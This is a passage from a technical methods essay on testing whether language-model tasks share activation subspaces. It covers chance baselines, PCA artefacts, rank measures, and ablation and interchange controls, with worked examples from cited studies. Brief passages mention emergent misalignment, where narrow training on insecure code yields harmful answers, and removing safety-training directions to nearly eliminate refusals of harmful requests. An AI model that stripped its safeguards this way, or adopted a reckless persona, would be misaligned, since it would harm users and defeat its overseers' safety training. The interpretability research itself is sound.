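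A random subspace of rank k captures, on average, k/d of the squared length of any vector in d dimensions. For 32 dimensions out of 4,096, this is about 0.8 percent. The squared lengths that the subspace captures from the d unit vectors along the axes always sum to k, and a random subspace is equally likely to have any orientation, so each axis contributes k/d on average. The expected overlap of two subspaces is b/d, where b is the larger rank.

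High-rank subspaces overlap a lot by chance. For one short text, tailcalled found that Llama-3-8B needed 1,886 directions to predict the text as well as it did with all 4,096. Two random subspaces of that rank overlap by 46 percent. The subspaces for four very different texts, including an email and a list of French translations, overlapped almost exactly as much as random subspaces of the same sizes would. Because tailcalled pooled all layers, the result doesn't rule out a shared subspace within a single layer.

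Failing to subtract chance can even reverse a comparison. Shao and colleagues measured how closely a pooled subspace from two tasks matched the one from all eight. The overlap was 0.92 for generated tokens and 0.88 for the last token of the prompt, so the first looks slightly more stable. But the eight-task subspaces had 2,961 and 456 dimensions, which puts the chance levels at 0.72 and 0.11. On a scale from 0 at chance to 1 at a perfect match, the scores are 0.71 and 0.87. (The two tasks were among the eight, which raises both figures somewhat.)

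### Ordinary activations as the baseline

The k/d baseline is too easy to beat, because activations are not spread evenly over all dimensions. Suppose 32 directions hold half the variance on any text. A 32-dimensional subspace that PCA fits to one task will then capture about half the variance of an unrelated task, which is 64 times k/d, although the tasks have nothing in common beyond being text. Shao and colleagues prove that the first k principal components always capture at least k/d of the variance, and exactly k/d only if the variance is equal in all directions.

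A stricter test compares the subspace with the directions that dominate ordinary activations. *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) makes this comparison in three small models. The prompts stated facts such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue" and ended with a question about one of the two people. Shu changed one person's color, recorded how the output of a middle attention layer changed, and calculated what share of that change's squared length lay in different rank-16 subspaces. The last row of the table is k/d for each model.

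| Subspace of rank 16 | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the task | 69.9% | 66.8% | 63.5% |
| Leading components of ordinary activations | 15.5% | 14.6% | 6.1% |
| Random | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The task subspace captures 34 to 81 times as much as random subspaces and 4.5 to 10 times as much as ordinary components. The comparison with ordinary components is the informative one, and it still shows a clear difference.

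Shu also asked whether the two people's colors use the same subspace, which required removing an overlap that the design builds in. Let a and b be +1 or −1 for the two colors, and write the activation as

h = μ + aA + bB + abI.

A and B are the separate effects of the two colors, and I is the effect of whether they match. Changing a alone moves the activation by 2(A ± I), and changing b alone moves it by 2(B ± I), where the sign depends on the color that stays fixed. Since I appears in both, the two sets of changes overlap even if A and B are perpendicular. After removing I, Shu found overlaps of 58, 59 and 33 percent between the rank-16 subspaces for A and B, compared with 10 to 15 percent for independent subspaces that reflected the covariance of ordinary activations.

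This is good evidence that the overlap exceeds the background, but it covers only two parts of a single task. Both attributes are colors, so some of the overlap could come from the color words themselves. The same baseline works for separate tasks. A researcher can estimate the covariance of activations on ordinary text, draw k random vectors with that covariance, make them perpendicular, and measure their overlap with the task subspace. Repeating this many times gives a distribution to compare with the observed overlap.

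### Outlier dimensions and single tokens

PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, so one coordinate or a few tokens can determine its first components. Suppose a coordinate equals 1,000 at one token in a hundred and 0 everywhere else. Its variance is 1,000² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9,900. If the other 4,095 coordinates each have variance 1, this coordinate accounts for 71 percent of the total variance. The massive activations that Delisle and Tan measured are at least as lopsided. If the tokens that produce these activations occur in every task, as line breaks often do, the tasks will appear to share a component that is unrelated to their content.

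An outlier direction can also hide sharing. If one direction holds 99.9 percent of a task's retained variance, at most one other direction can reach DecodeShare's threshold of 0.1 percent in that task. The strict rule requires a direction to reach the threshold in every task, so at most two directions can count as shared, even if the other tasks have more in common.

It helps to repeat the analysis without the tokens whose activations have unusually large norms, and again without the first principal component. Another option is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before PCA. A later intervention then has to subtract DUUᵀD⁻¹(h − μ) from an original activation h instead of UUᵀ(h − μ), where D is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations and the columns of U span the subspace in the rescaled coordinates.

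### Fixing and matching the ranks

Two overlaps are comparable only if the subspaces have the same ranks. Suppose two tasks share their first direction and all their later directions are perpendicular. Their overlap is 1 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 2 and 0.25 at rank 4. A researcher who picks the rank after seeing the results can choose which of these overlaps to report.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how much the interpretation of an overlap between subspaces depends on what it is compared with. Training on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, can make models give harmful answers on many topics. Nadaf looked for a common structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. He ran each response through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious.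 The differences between the activations gave a rank-4 "persona" subspace for each of four domains, including code and sports. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, which is 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120.

That ratio is hard to interpret without the rank. An overlap can't exceed 1, so the largest possible ratio is 1,280 at rank 4 and 640 at rank 8, where even identical subspaces couldn't reach 657.

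Nadaf also built subspaces for style, such as formal against casual, with the same rank and number of prompt pairs. These overlapped between domains by 0.801, more than the persona subspaces did. High overlap is therefore not specific to persona, and a contrast that looks much the same in every domain will produce it. To test whether persona was just a kind of style, Nadaf fitted a rank-8 core to each contrast across domains. The persona core overlapped the style core by 0.182, so most of the persona core lies outside the style core, though the overlap is still far above the chance level of 0.0016.

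Nadaf adds that persona subspaces from different domains overlap each other 2.8 times as much as persona overlaps style. This ratio is hard to interpret because it divides an overlap between single-domain subspaces at rank 4 by an overlap between combined cores at rank 8. A matched comparison would measure the overlap between the persona subspace from one domain and the style subspace from another, both at rank 4.

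### Leaving a task out

A subspace fits the tasks used to estimate it partly because it was fitted to them. In Nadaf's study, the shared core of rank 8 captured 89 to 94 percent of each domain's subspace. Four subspaces of rank 4 span at most 16 dimensions. Even if all four are perpendicular, the best eight of those dimensions capture at least half of each subspace on average. If the core was fitted to the same four subspaces, the baseline is 50 percent, not the 8/5,120 expected from a random subspace of rank 8.

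Leave-one-task-out estimation avoids the problem. The researcher fits the subspace without one task, then compares how much of that task's variance it captures with how much the same number of ordinary components capture. The researcher must also choose the threshold, rank and layer without the omitted task. Shao and colleagues used the method mainly for their causal tests. Removing a subspace fitted without a task still lowered accuracy on that task, from 27.4 to 15.1 percent on average.

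When one task is left out, none of the remaining tasks should closely resemble it. DecodeShare's tasks include two sets of arithmetic problems, which shared 157 directions, compared with about 123 for pairs of tasks from different categories. Leaving out only one arithmetic set is therefore an easier test than leaving out both.

The choice of held-out data also limits the conclusion, because a direction that transfers to new names may not transfer to new words. Shu fitted a single direction for whether two people's colors match, and it captured 80 to 89 percent of the corresponding variation for names not used in fitting. In another test, where matching attributes were expressed in different words, a direction for matching distinguished "same" from "different" with only 50 to 64 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50.

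### From common variation to common use

If a subspace explains more variance than ordinary components of the same rank on tasks left out of the estimation, that is evidence that several tasks' activations vary along common directions, beyond what the model's general background explains. The subspace can still represent something different in each task. Suppose a coordinate is +1 for large numbers and −1 for small ones in an arithmetic task, and +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no" in a reading task. Its variance is the same in both tasks, so it passes every test that relies on variance alone.

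The direction may also have no effect on later layers, as in the earlier example with two coordinates, or affect them differently on different sets of prompts. Shu added the same vector at the same strength to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations on two sets of prompts that used different color words. The output shifted slightly toward the color of the person in the question on one set, and slightly toward the other person's color on the second.

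## Measuring how many dimensions the tasks share

The number of dimensions in a shared subspace helps to identify what it represents, because a compact variable should occupy few dimensions and shared infrastructure usually occupies more. But "number of dimensions" has at least three meanings, and the count for the same activations can differ greatly depending on which one is used.

### Linear rank, effective rank and intrinsic dimension

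The linear rank of a set of activations is the number of independent directions along which they vary at all. It equals the number of nonzero eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, where each eigenvalue is the variance along one principal component. Noise adds a little variance in every direction, so recorded activations nearly always have the highest rank that the number of prompts and the width of the model allow.

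Effective rank discounts directions with little variance. The usual measure is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is D. Suppose instead that one direction has variance 9 and nine others have variance 1 each. The linear rank is 10, but the eigenvalues sum to 18 and their squares sum to 90, so PR is 324/90, or 3.6.

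Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the activations lie, even if that surface is curved. The circle (cos θ, sin θ) has intrinsic dimension 1, because θ alone determines the point, but its linear rank is 2. Projecting the circle onto a line loses information. On the first axis, for example, the points at 60 and 300 degrees both land at 0.5. The helix (cos θ, sin θ, θ/5) also has intrinsic dimension 1, but its linear rank is 3. Adding the coordinates cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to cos 10θ, sin 10θ to the circle gives a curve whose intrinsic dimension is still 1 but whose linear rank is 20. If θ is spread evenly around the circle, all 20 variances are equal, so the participation ratio (PR) is also 20.

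Tasks can share a compact variable even when the linear rank is high, because the variable may lie along a curve that spans many dimensions. To test for this, a researcher can fit the curve on some tasks and check whether each value of the variable falls at the same place on it in a held-out task.

TwoNN, a common estimator of intrinsic dimension, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbor by its distance to its nearest neighbor. In d dimensions, the number of points within a radius r grows as r^d, and this ratio exceeds x with probability x^(−d). The median ratio is therefore 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.035 in 20 dimensions. Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, applied TwoNN to last-token activations from 5,000 prompts per dataset. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general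 knowledge, the estimates were roughly 15 to 30, depending on the layer and on how many worked examples the prompt contained. The average over layers peaked at five examples, so the estimate depends on the prompt format as well as the task.

TwoNN is also sensitive to noise, which affects the shortest distances most. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found that TwoNN gave values well above the true dimension on noisy simulated data. The corrected participation ratio they propose, computed within small neighborhoods, recovered the true value.

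A low intrinsic dimension is not evidence that the tasks share dimensions. Suppose each of eight tasks has its own circle, and the eight circles lie in mutually perpendicular planes. A point's nearest neighbors are on its own circle, so TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 1 for the pooled activations, even though their linear rank is 16 and the tasks have no direction in common.

### Reconstruction and behavior at each rank

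Like the reconstruction share, these numbers don't depend on what later layers do with the activations. A better measure of a shared subspace's size is how much each added dimension helps on a held-out task.

1. Choose the layer, the token position and the estimator, then fit an ordered list of directions without the held-out task.

2. For ranks 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the width of the model, compute the reconstruction share on the held-out task.

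3. At each rank, intervene on the activations and measure the share of behavior recovered, B(k) = (m_k − m₀) / (m_full − m₀). Here m_k is performance at rank k, m₀ is performance at rank 0 and m_full is performance with the full activation. If accuracy is 25 percent at rank 0, 77 percent at rank 8 and 90 percent with the full activation, B(8) is 52/65, or 80 percent.

4. Draw the same curves for random subspaces, for the leading components of ordinary activations, and for a subspace fitted to separate prompts from the held-out task itself. If the last of these does much better than the shared subspace at the same rank, the held-out task relies on directions that the other tasks don't supply.

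5. Repeat with each task held out, and resample the prompts to see how much the curves vary.

Step 3 can use either of two interventions, which test different things. The researcher can keep only the subspace and set everything else to its mean, which tests whether the subspace contains everything the later layers need. Alternatively, the researcher can use interchange and count how often the donor's answer appears, in which case m_full comes from whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation. Interchange leaves the rest of the model's processing intact, so it can isolate a variable that would be useless on its own.

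When an experiment keeps only the subspace and fills in the rest of the activation with the held-out task's own mean, the model may be able to identify the task from that mean, even at rank 0. Using the mean of the other tasks instead removes this information, and comparing performance between the two versions shows how much it contributed.

Suppose a held-out task depends on one variable with variance 4 and on 50 infrastructure directions with variance 1 each. At rank 1, PCA finds the variable. The reconstruction share is only 4/54, or 7 percent, but interchange already recovers all of the behavior. Keeping only the subspace may require all 51 directions. More generally, the explanations predict these curves:

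| Shared subspace contains | Reconstruction share | Interchange | Keeping only the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact variable | May still be small when behavior recovers | Rises to nearly 100% within a few dimensions, then levels off | Stays low, unless the output needs little besides the variable |
| Higher-rank infrastructure | Rises gradually | Stays near 0 | Rises gradually over tens or hundreds of dimensions |
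| Both | Rises gradually, sometimes after a jump | Rises steeply, then levels off | Often rises early, then improves slowly |

If the held-out task also has structure that the other tasks lack, the interchange curve may level off well below 100 percent, while the subspace fitted to that task reaches a higher percentage.

The order of the directions also affects the curves. If the variable in the example had variance 0.5 instead of 4, PCA would place it 51st. Interchange would recover nothing up to rank 50 and everything at rank 51, although the variable still has one dimension. A late rise can therefore result from low variance rather than many dimensions. To check, the researcher can rank the directions by their causal effect on the tasks used for fitting.

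### What changes the apparent rank

Many studies report the number of components that hold 95 percent of the variance. That number depends on how much variance the background has relative to the shared variables. Suppose one shared variable has variance 50 along one direction, and 500 other directions have variance 1 each. Reaching 95 percent of the total of 550 takes 474 directions. If the shared variable's variance were 10,000, one direction would be enough, though there would still be only one shared variable. DecodeShare's variance threshold has a similar effect on its count of shared directions.

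Small samples make the effective rank too low. When the researcher records every coordinate of the activations, the scaling law that Chun and colleagues derive becomes approximately

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/PR_true,

where P is the number of independent prompts. With a true participation ratio of 100, 50 prompts give about 33, 100 prompts give 50 and 500 prompts give 83. The law assumes that activations have similar lengths, which massive activations violate, so these figures are only a guide. Many tokens from the same prompt also count for less than the same number of separate prompts.

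Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out the terms in which a prompt is paired with itself. They tested this on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low, while the corrected one stayed close to its value for the full set. When the corrected estimator is impractical, a researcher can recompute the rank on increasingly large subsets and check that the rank stops growing.

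PCA on the averages of T tasks returns at most T − 1 directions, so the number of tasks can limit how many dimensions it finds. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example that uses languages instead of tasks, comparing activations for the same problem in different languages. Its estimator based on the averages of 11 languages can't exceed rank 10. Another estimator, which fits the differences for individual problems, doesn't have this limit. On held-out math problems in one Qwen2.5 model, it captured 47.9 percent of the squared length of the translation differences at rank 10 and 74.0 percent at rank 100, while a random subspace of rank 100 captured 2.8 percent. A researcher using only the averages could mistake the limit of 10 for a property of the model.

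Adding tasks can also inflate the rank of a pooled subspace. If the tasks share c directions and each adds r of its own, the pooled rank for T tasks is c + rT. With c = 4 and r = 3, two tasks give a rank of 10 and eight tasks give 28. Plotting the pooled rank against the number of tasks helps separate shared from task-specific directions, because the shared contribution levels off while the task-specific contribution keeps growing. Related tasks add fewer new directions than unrelated ones, so the plot should be repeated with the tasks added in different orders.

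### When variance and behavior come apart

The curves for reconstruction and behavior can differ greatly in real models. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) measured both curves in six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two of the 768 directions hold 90 percent of the variance. Removing the variation along those two directions while preserving the mean had almost no effect. Keeping only the first 32 principal components, which hold 99 percent of the variance, raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269.

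Adding small vectors to the activations gave a similar result. Quemy measured how much each vector changed the model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The divergence averaged 0.12 for eight high-variance directions and 0.56 for eight random ones. It was 6.0 for eight directions chosen because the output is sensitive to them.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) shows even more clearly why 95 percent cut-offs can mislead. Keeping eight dimensions of GPT-2's activations preserved about 95 percent of the variance, but perplexity was 3,441. In a Mistral model, the 128 leading principal components overlapped by only 4 percent with the 128 directions best correlated with a later layer. If the model has 4,096 dimensions and the paper measures overlap as in the previous section, chance alone would give about 3 percent.

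Variance is less misleading in the final layers of Pythia-70m and the Qwen models that Quemy tested, where it is spread over many more directions. There, choosing 32 directions by variance worked about as well as choosing them by their effect on the model's token scores. All six models still needed 71 to 88 percent of their final layer's width to keep perplexity within 5 percent of normal. For GPT-2 small, this meant 640 dimensions. Allowing a 15 percent increase reduced the number to 384, and a 50 percent increase reduced it to 256. Improvement never slowed suddenly as dimensions were added, so any single "required rank" depends on the chosen tolerance.

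These large numbers don't rule out low-dimensional variables, because predicting the next word of Wikipedia text requires almost everything the model can do. Narrower questions required far fewer dimensions. Six coordinates fitted to a middle layer of GPT-2 explained 72 percent of the variance in how uncertain the model was about the next token. In a test with compressed activations, 34 percent of tokens needed at most eight coordinates and 39 percent needed more than 128, with rare words needing the most. An average over all tokens would hide this difference, just as an average over a task's easy and hard items can.

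Even within a subspace that affects a model's behavior, the directions with the most variance may not have the largest causal effects. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) examines the directions along which safety training changed models' activations. Removing one such direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests in a Gemma model, whereas Qwen and Llama models required removing about 20. Ranking the directions by variance gave the same order as ranking them by causal effect in Gemma, but not in Llama.

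### Fitting the subspace to behavior

If variance gives the wrong order, one can fit the subspace to the output instead. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration with image classifiers in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights, then "stitched" each pair together with a linear map that turned the first network's activations at one layer into input for the rest of the second network.

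Csiszárik and colleagues restricted the map between the two networks' activations to rank 4, 8 or 16. They fitted one version by minimizing the squared distance to the second network's activations, which favored directions with high variance. They fitted another by minimizing the difference between the stitched network's final output and the second network's. At each rank, the version trained on the output classified images more accurately. In a test without the rank limit, they started from the least-squares map and continued training it on the output. This improved performance but made the activations match less closely.

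The directions useful for prediction also differed from the leading principal components in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026), which uses language-model activations to predict the brain activity of people listening to speech. A subspace fitted to predict this activity predicted it as well as the full activations did, with 1 to 3 percent of their dimensions.

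The equivalent for shared subspaces is to train a subspace of each rank k on the model's behavior on some tasks and measure B(k) on the others. This avoids the overestimate of rank that PCA can give when an important direction has little variance. Held-out tasks matter even more here than with PCA, because a subspace trained on behavior can more easily fit the peculiarities of its training tasks.

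### Syntax and content in the variance spectrum

Dropping low-variance directions might also remove some kinds of information more than others. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) studied 27 contrasts between words, such as male and female or a verb and its past tense, in 17 models. They found a direction for each contrast by averaging the differences between the activations for paired words. They compared this direction with the principal directions of the unembedding matrix, which converts final activations into token scores.

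When directions were added in order from most variance to least, a random vector reached half its squared length once the included directions held 76 percent of the variance. The contrast directions took 93 percent on average, so about half their squared length lay in directions holding the last 7 percent. Subtracting paired words could produce this result by canceling what the words have in common, but Acharya and colleagues found the same tendency in several models with two methods that don't subtract pairs. In two Llama models and one other, however, the contrast directions reached half their squared length no later than random vectors, or only negligibly later.

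The evidence about syntax is weaker. Acharya and colleagues trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from either the top or the bottom tenth of the directions. Classifiers using the top tenth were more accurate in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and slightly less accurate in the other two, both Qwen2.5 models. Classifiers using all directions were far more accurate than either, at 78 to 86 percent. Of the 27 contrasts, 16 concern word forms, and contrasts between verb forms lay about as far into the low-variance part as contrasts between meanings.

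The study suggests that a variance cut-off can remove directions that distinguish words, but it doesn't support a clean division between syntax in the directions with large singular values and content in those with small ones. It analyzed the spectrum of the unembedding matrix, not of the activations, and its contrasts involve single words. Researchers would need to repeat the analysis with activation variance before applying the result to a PCA cut-off.

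### A low-rank core that needs more dimensions

A subspace can account for the main behavior while many weaker directions make that behavior precise. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, found this in a recurrent network of 512 units. The network controlled an agent on a virtual track and earned a reward by stopping in a particular zone. On half the trials no cue marked the zone, so the network had to compute the agent's location by adding up its speed over time.

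The activity along the first two principal components formed a loop, and position on the loop corresponded to location on the track. This is a real example of a one-dimensional variable represented on a curve that spans two linear dimensions. The two components also causally affected the agent's behavior. When Hawes and Nolan fixed them at values for a location near the reward zone, the agent stopped all along the track.

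Four components were enough to track location, but the agent needed 15 components to collect more than 99 percent of rewards, and more than 35 at speeds it hadn't encountered in training. Components with little variance could still matter. The sixth held only 4.1 percent of the variance, yet fixing it at its mean cut rewards on trials without a cue by 93 percent.

Hawes and Nolan then reduced the rank of the matrix of connection weights between units by writing it as a sum of rank-1 matrices, called modes, and keeping only the strongest. Networks with five modes earned more than 75 percent of rewards, but they needed at least 224 to earn more than 99 percent. At half the usual speed, networks with 128 modes earned nothing on trials without a cue.

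The weaker modes corrected errors. After a sudden change in speed, the full network's estimate of its location was wrong, then recovered at the next step. When Hawes and Nolan reduced the connections to rank 2 just before that step, the error remained.

These ranks can't be compared directly with the rank of a language model's activations, because they describe a weight matrix in a much smaller and different kind of network trained on one navigation task. But the experiment suggests that measuring B(k) on unusual inputs as well as typical ones would be useful for language models too. A rank that is sufficient for two-digit addition may not be sufficient for longer numbers, even if the model uses the same variable for both.

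### When to call a subspace compact

A subspace is compact only relative to something else. The model's width is the easiest comparison but also the least demanding. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a subspace of rank 200 is under 5 percent of the width but could still be general-purpose machinery.

Comparing the rank with the number and type of variables the tasks need is more informative. A yes-or-no variable needs one dimension, and a position on a cycle needs at least two in a flat subspace. A variable with ten unordered values can use up to nine, as can the averages of ten tasks. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports an effective rank of about 4 to 5 for directions marking different situations, which is small by this standard. Tang and colleagues used 68 to 73 dimensions for a relation, which is small relative to the model's width but less clearly small relative to the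 variable.

Calling a subspace "compact" also requires that behavior on held-out tasks stop improving at about the claimed rank. If rank 8 recovers 70 percent of the behavior and recovery keeps rising to rank 300, the first eight dimensions are at most a low-rank core. "Compact" would be a fair description of a rank-4 subspace's size if it recovered 95 percent of the effect of whole-state patching on every held-out task, including unusual inputs, and further dimensions added less than the measurement uncertainty. The researcher would still have to show, with matched controls, that the effect is specific to this subspace and that not just any intervention of similar size would produce it.

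## Removing and restoring the subspace with matched controls

Ablation and interchange both replace the part of an activation that lies in the subspace, but they replace it with different things. In the table, the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the subspace, and μ is the mean activation. The activation on the current prompt is h, the activation on a donor prompt is h′, and the activation in a run damaged by ablation is g.

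| Intervention | New activation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | h − UUᵀh | Whether the model needs anything in the subspace, including its usual level |
| Mean ablation | h − UUᵀ(h − μ) | Whether the model needs the way the subspace varies between inputs |
| Mean ablation of the complement | μ + UUᵀ(h − μ) | Whether variation in the subspace is enough for the behavior |
| Restoration | g + UUᵀ(h − g) | Whether returning the removed part repairs the damage |
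| Interchange | h + UUᵀ(h′ − h) | Whether the subspace carries a value that decides the answer |
| Interchange of the complement | h′ + UUᵀ(h − h′) | Whether everything outside the subspace can decide the answer without it |

Zero-ablating the complement leaves only UUᵀh, the activation's projection onto the subspace. This also removes the activation's usual value along every other direction, which alone may break the model. If U spans the whole space, interchange patches the whole state, and the resulting effect is the benchmark for a smaller subspace.

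The results of interchanging the subspace and of interchanging its complement are most informative when compared. If only interchanging the subspace changes the answer to the donor's, the subspace carries the variable. If both interchanges do, the model probably represents the variable in both places. If neither does, the answer may depend on a combination of the two parts, or the model may already have copied the variable to another token.

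### Why zero is not neutral

Suppose a coordinate is 6 on prompts whose answer is "yes" and 4 on prompts whose answer is "no", and later layers answer "yes" when it is above 5. Setting the coordinate to zero gives those layers a strong signal for "no", so the model answers "no" to everything. Accuracy falls to 50 percent, which is also what we would see if the ablation had erased the information.

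Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. They pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer. Let m be the midpoint of the coordinate's two values and Δ the partner's value minus the prompt's own. A replacement value v then has the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The prompt's own value has a dose of +1, the partner's value −1 and the midpoint 0. In the example, setting the value to zero gives a dose of −5 on "yes" prompts and +5 on "no" prompts, so it pushes the first group far past the opposite answer and exaggerates the second group's signal. Setting the value to zero gives a dose of 0 only if the midpoint is zero. For a subspace, the intervention at dose λ is h + kUUᵀ(h′ − h), where k = (1 − λ)/2. With k = ½, it removes the difference between the two prompts in the subspace but keeps what they have in common.

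Using several doses also helps when later components compensate for an ablation, which can make the ablated component look less important than it is. Ahmad and colleagues had four models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the model's preference for the correct verdict. Some later neurons normally counteract these. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the preference by 2.1 units in a normal run, but raised it by up to 3.9 when the earlier signal was inverted strongly enough. An ablation therefore measures only the loss of accuracy that remains after this compensation. Of 81 later directions that Ahmad and colleagues selected for their truth-related vocabulary, 52 compensated in this way, roughly in proportion to the dose.

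Zero and mean ablation have similar effects when the mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applied both to units that it had linked to grammatical phenomena. In five models whose mean activations were nearly zero, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.99 or higher. In GPT-2, where the means are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.54.

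Zero and mean ablation differ most clearly in their effects on massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that setting four of them to zero in Llama-2-7B lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94 percent. The size of the change alone can't explain this difference, because mean ablation also makes large changes. The largest of these activations averages about 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so replacing it with its mean typically shifts it by hundreds of times the median activation of 0.2.

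*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats a large loss under zero ablation only as evidence that the model depends on the component's mean and variation taken together. For a shared subspace, that loss could come entirely from removing a constant mean.

The choice of mean also matters because a mean from one task, unlike a mean over all tasks, preserves information about which task the model is doing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with the mean over altered inputs from the task under test. A study of shared subspaces can report results for both the single-task mean and the all-task mean.

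### What each control rules out

| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Random subspace of equal rank | Removing any k dimensions would do this much damage |
| Control with equal removed energy | The intervention simply made a larger change to the activation |
| Top-variance directions of ordinary activations | The model needs its dominant directions on any text |
| Complement | The rest of the activation carries the variable as well |
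| Donor from another input | Restoration works only because it returns that prompt's own answer |
| Held-out task | The subspace matters only for the tasks used to estimate it |

A random subspace is the easiest control but a weak one, because at low rank it holds so little of an activation that removing it barely changes anything. Random controls can still be informative. When *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* replaced its selected units with an average activation, performance fell by 7.88 percent, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82 percent, so most of the loss had little to do with which units the study had selected.

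The removed energy is the average of ‖Uᵀh‖² for a zero ablation, ‖Uᵀ(h − μ)‖² for a mean ablation, and ‖Uᵀ(h′ − h)‖² for an interchange. One way to match the control's removed energy to the shared subspace's is to keep the control's rank and multiply what it subtracts by a factor α. If the shared subspace has an energy of 36 and the control has an energy of 4, α must be 3, because the energy grows with α². But when U is the control's basis, h − 3UUᵀh reverses the control's component and doubles its size instead of removing it, which may push the activation outside its normal range.

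The other way is to keep α at 1 and add directions to the control until its energy matches the subspace's. This avoids the reversal but removes a little from each of many directions instead of a lot from a few. Neither match is perfect, so it makes sense to run both controls.

### Removing DecodeShare's directions

Shao and colleagues use zero ablation, h − αUUᵀh, only at the tokens the model generates, so its processing of the prompt stays intact. To separate poor decisions from badly formatted answers, they score most tasks by forced choice, comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the given options. They used forced choice to measure the drop mentioned earlier, from 44.1 to 28.5 percent after removing the 32-dimensional subspace at layer 10 of Llama-2-7B.

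One comparison with controls used three subspaces of rank 48: a shared subspace estimated from generated tokens, another estimated from the last token of each prompt, and a random one. Each was removed separately at the generated tokens on seven multiple-choice tasks. The appendix repeats the comparison at other ranks with eight forced-choice tasks and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems for which the model writes out its answer. The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points.

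| Tasks | Rank | Baseline accuracy | Subspace from generated tokens | Subspace from prompts | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven multiple-choice tasks | 48 | 50.8% | −19.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Eight forced-choice tasks | 16 | 48.8% | −12.6 | −12.1 | about 0 |
| Eight forced-choice tasks | 126 | 48.8% | −19.0 | −18.2 | +0.1 |
| GSM8K | 126 | 19.6% | −19.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Removing the random subspace does no harm in any of the tests, so removing the same number of dimensions is not enough to cause the damage. The results for prompt-estimated directions conflict. Removing them had no effect on the seven tasks, which led Shao and colleagues to conclude that a subspace must come from generated tokens to affect the model's decisions. They present the appendix as further support, but on its eight forced-choice tasks, removing the prompt-estimated directions did almost as much damage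 on average as removing the generated-token ones. The main exception was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy at rank 126 fell from 68.0 to 50.8 percent without the generated-token directions but only to 62.6 percent without the prompt-estimated ones. The difference is clearer when the model writes out its answers. It is large on GSM8K, and in a similar test on StrategyQA, another set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 43.8 to 10.5 percent without the generated-token directions but only to 41.4 percent without the prompt-estimated ones. On most of the forced-choice tasks, the damage may come from losing any of several sets of prominent directions, which fits general machinery better than one particular shared variable.

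The energy controls are stronger evidence that the choice of directions matters. Shao and colleagues drew these controls from directions that had not passed their test for sharing. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions with five options each, the baseline was 51.7 percent:

| Strength of removal | Shared subspace | Control of fixed rank, rescaled | Control with added directions |
|---|---|---|---|
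| α = 0.5 | 50.2% | 51.4% | 50.5% |
| α = 0.75 | 38.6% | 51.1% | 51.8% |
| α = 1 | 21.7% | 47.8% | 54.0% |
| α = 1.5 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 50.9% |

At α = 1, the enlarged control removed 1,843 directions to match the energy of the shared subspace, and accuracy didn't fall. From α = 1.25 onward, it stayed at 2,705 directions, presumably because no more were available, so its energy no longer matched that of the shared subspace. The rescaled control did little damage up to α = 1 but nearly as much as the shared subspace at α = 1.5. A large enough change in unshared directions can therefore also bring accuracy close to chance.

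Both controls match total energy, which includes the energy of the mean. An intervention that mostly removes the mean can therefore remove as much energy as one that mostly removes variation around it. As a result, the controls can't distinguish whether removing the shared subspace affected the model through the loss of the mean or the loss of the variation.

Removing the subspace lowers forced-choice accuracy less when the subspace is estimated without the task under test. In Shao and colleagues' version of this control, average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 40.1 to 33.9 percent, while the random control left it at 40.3 percent. CommonsenseQA lost 4.1 points, compared with 30.2 in the seven-task comparison. The two tests may differ in more than the held-out task, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that the 19.5-point average drop overstates the drop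 on a new task.

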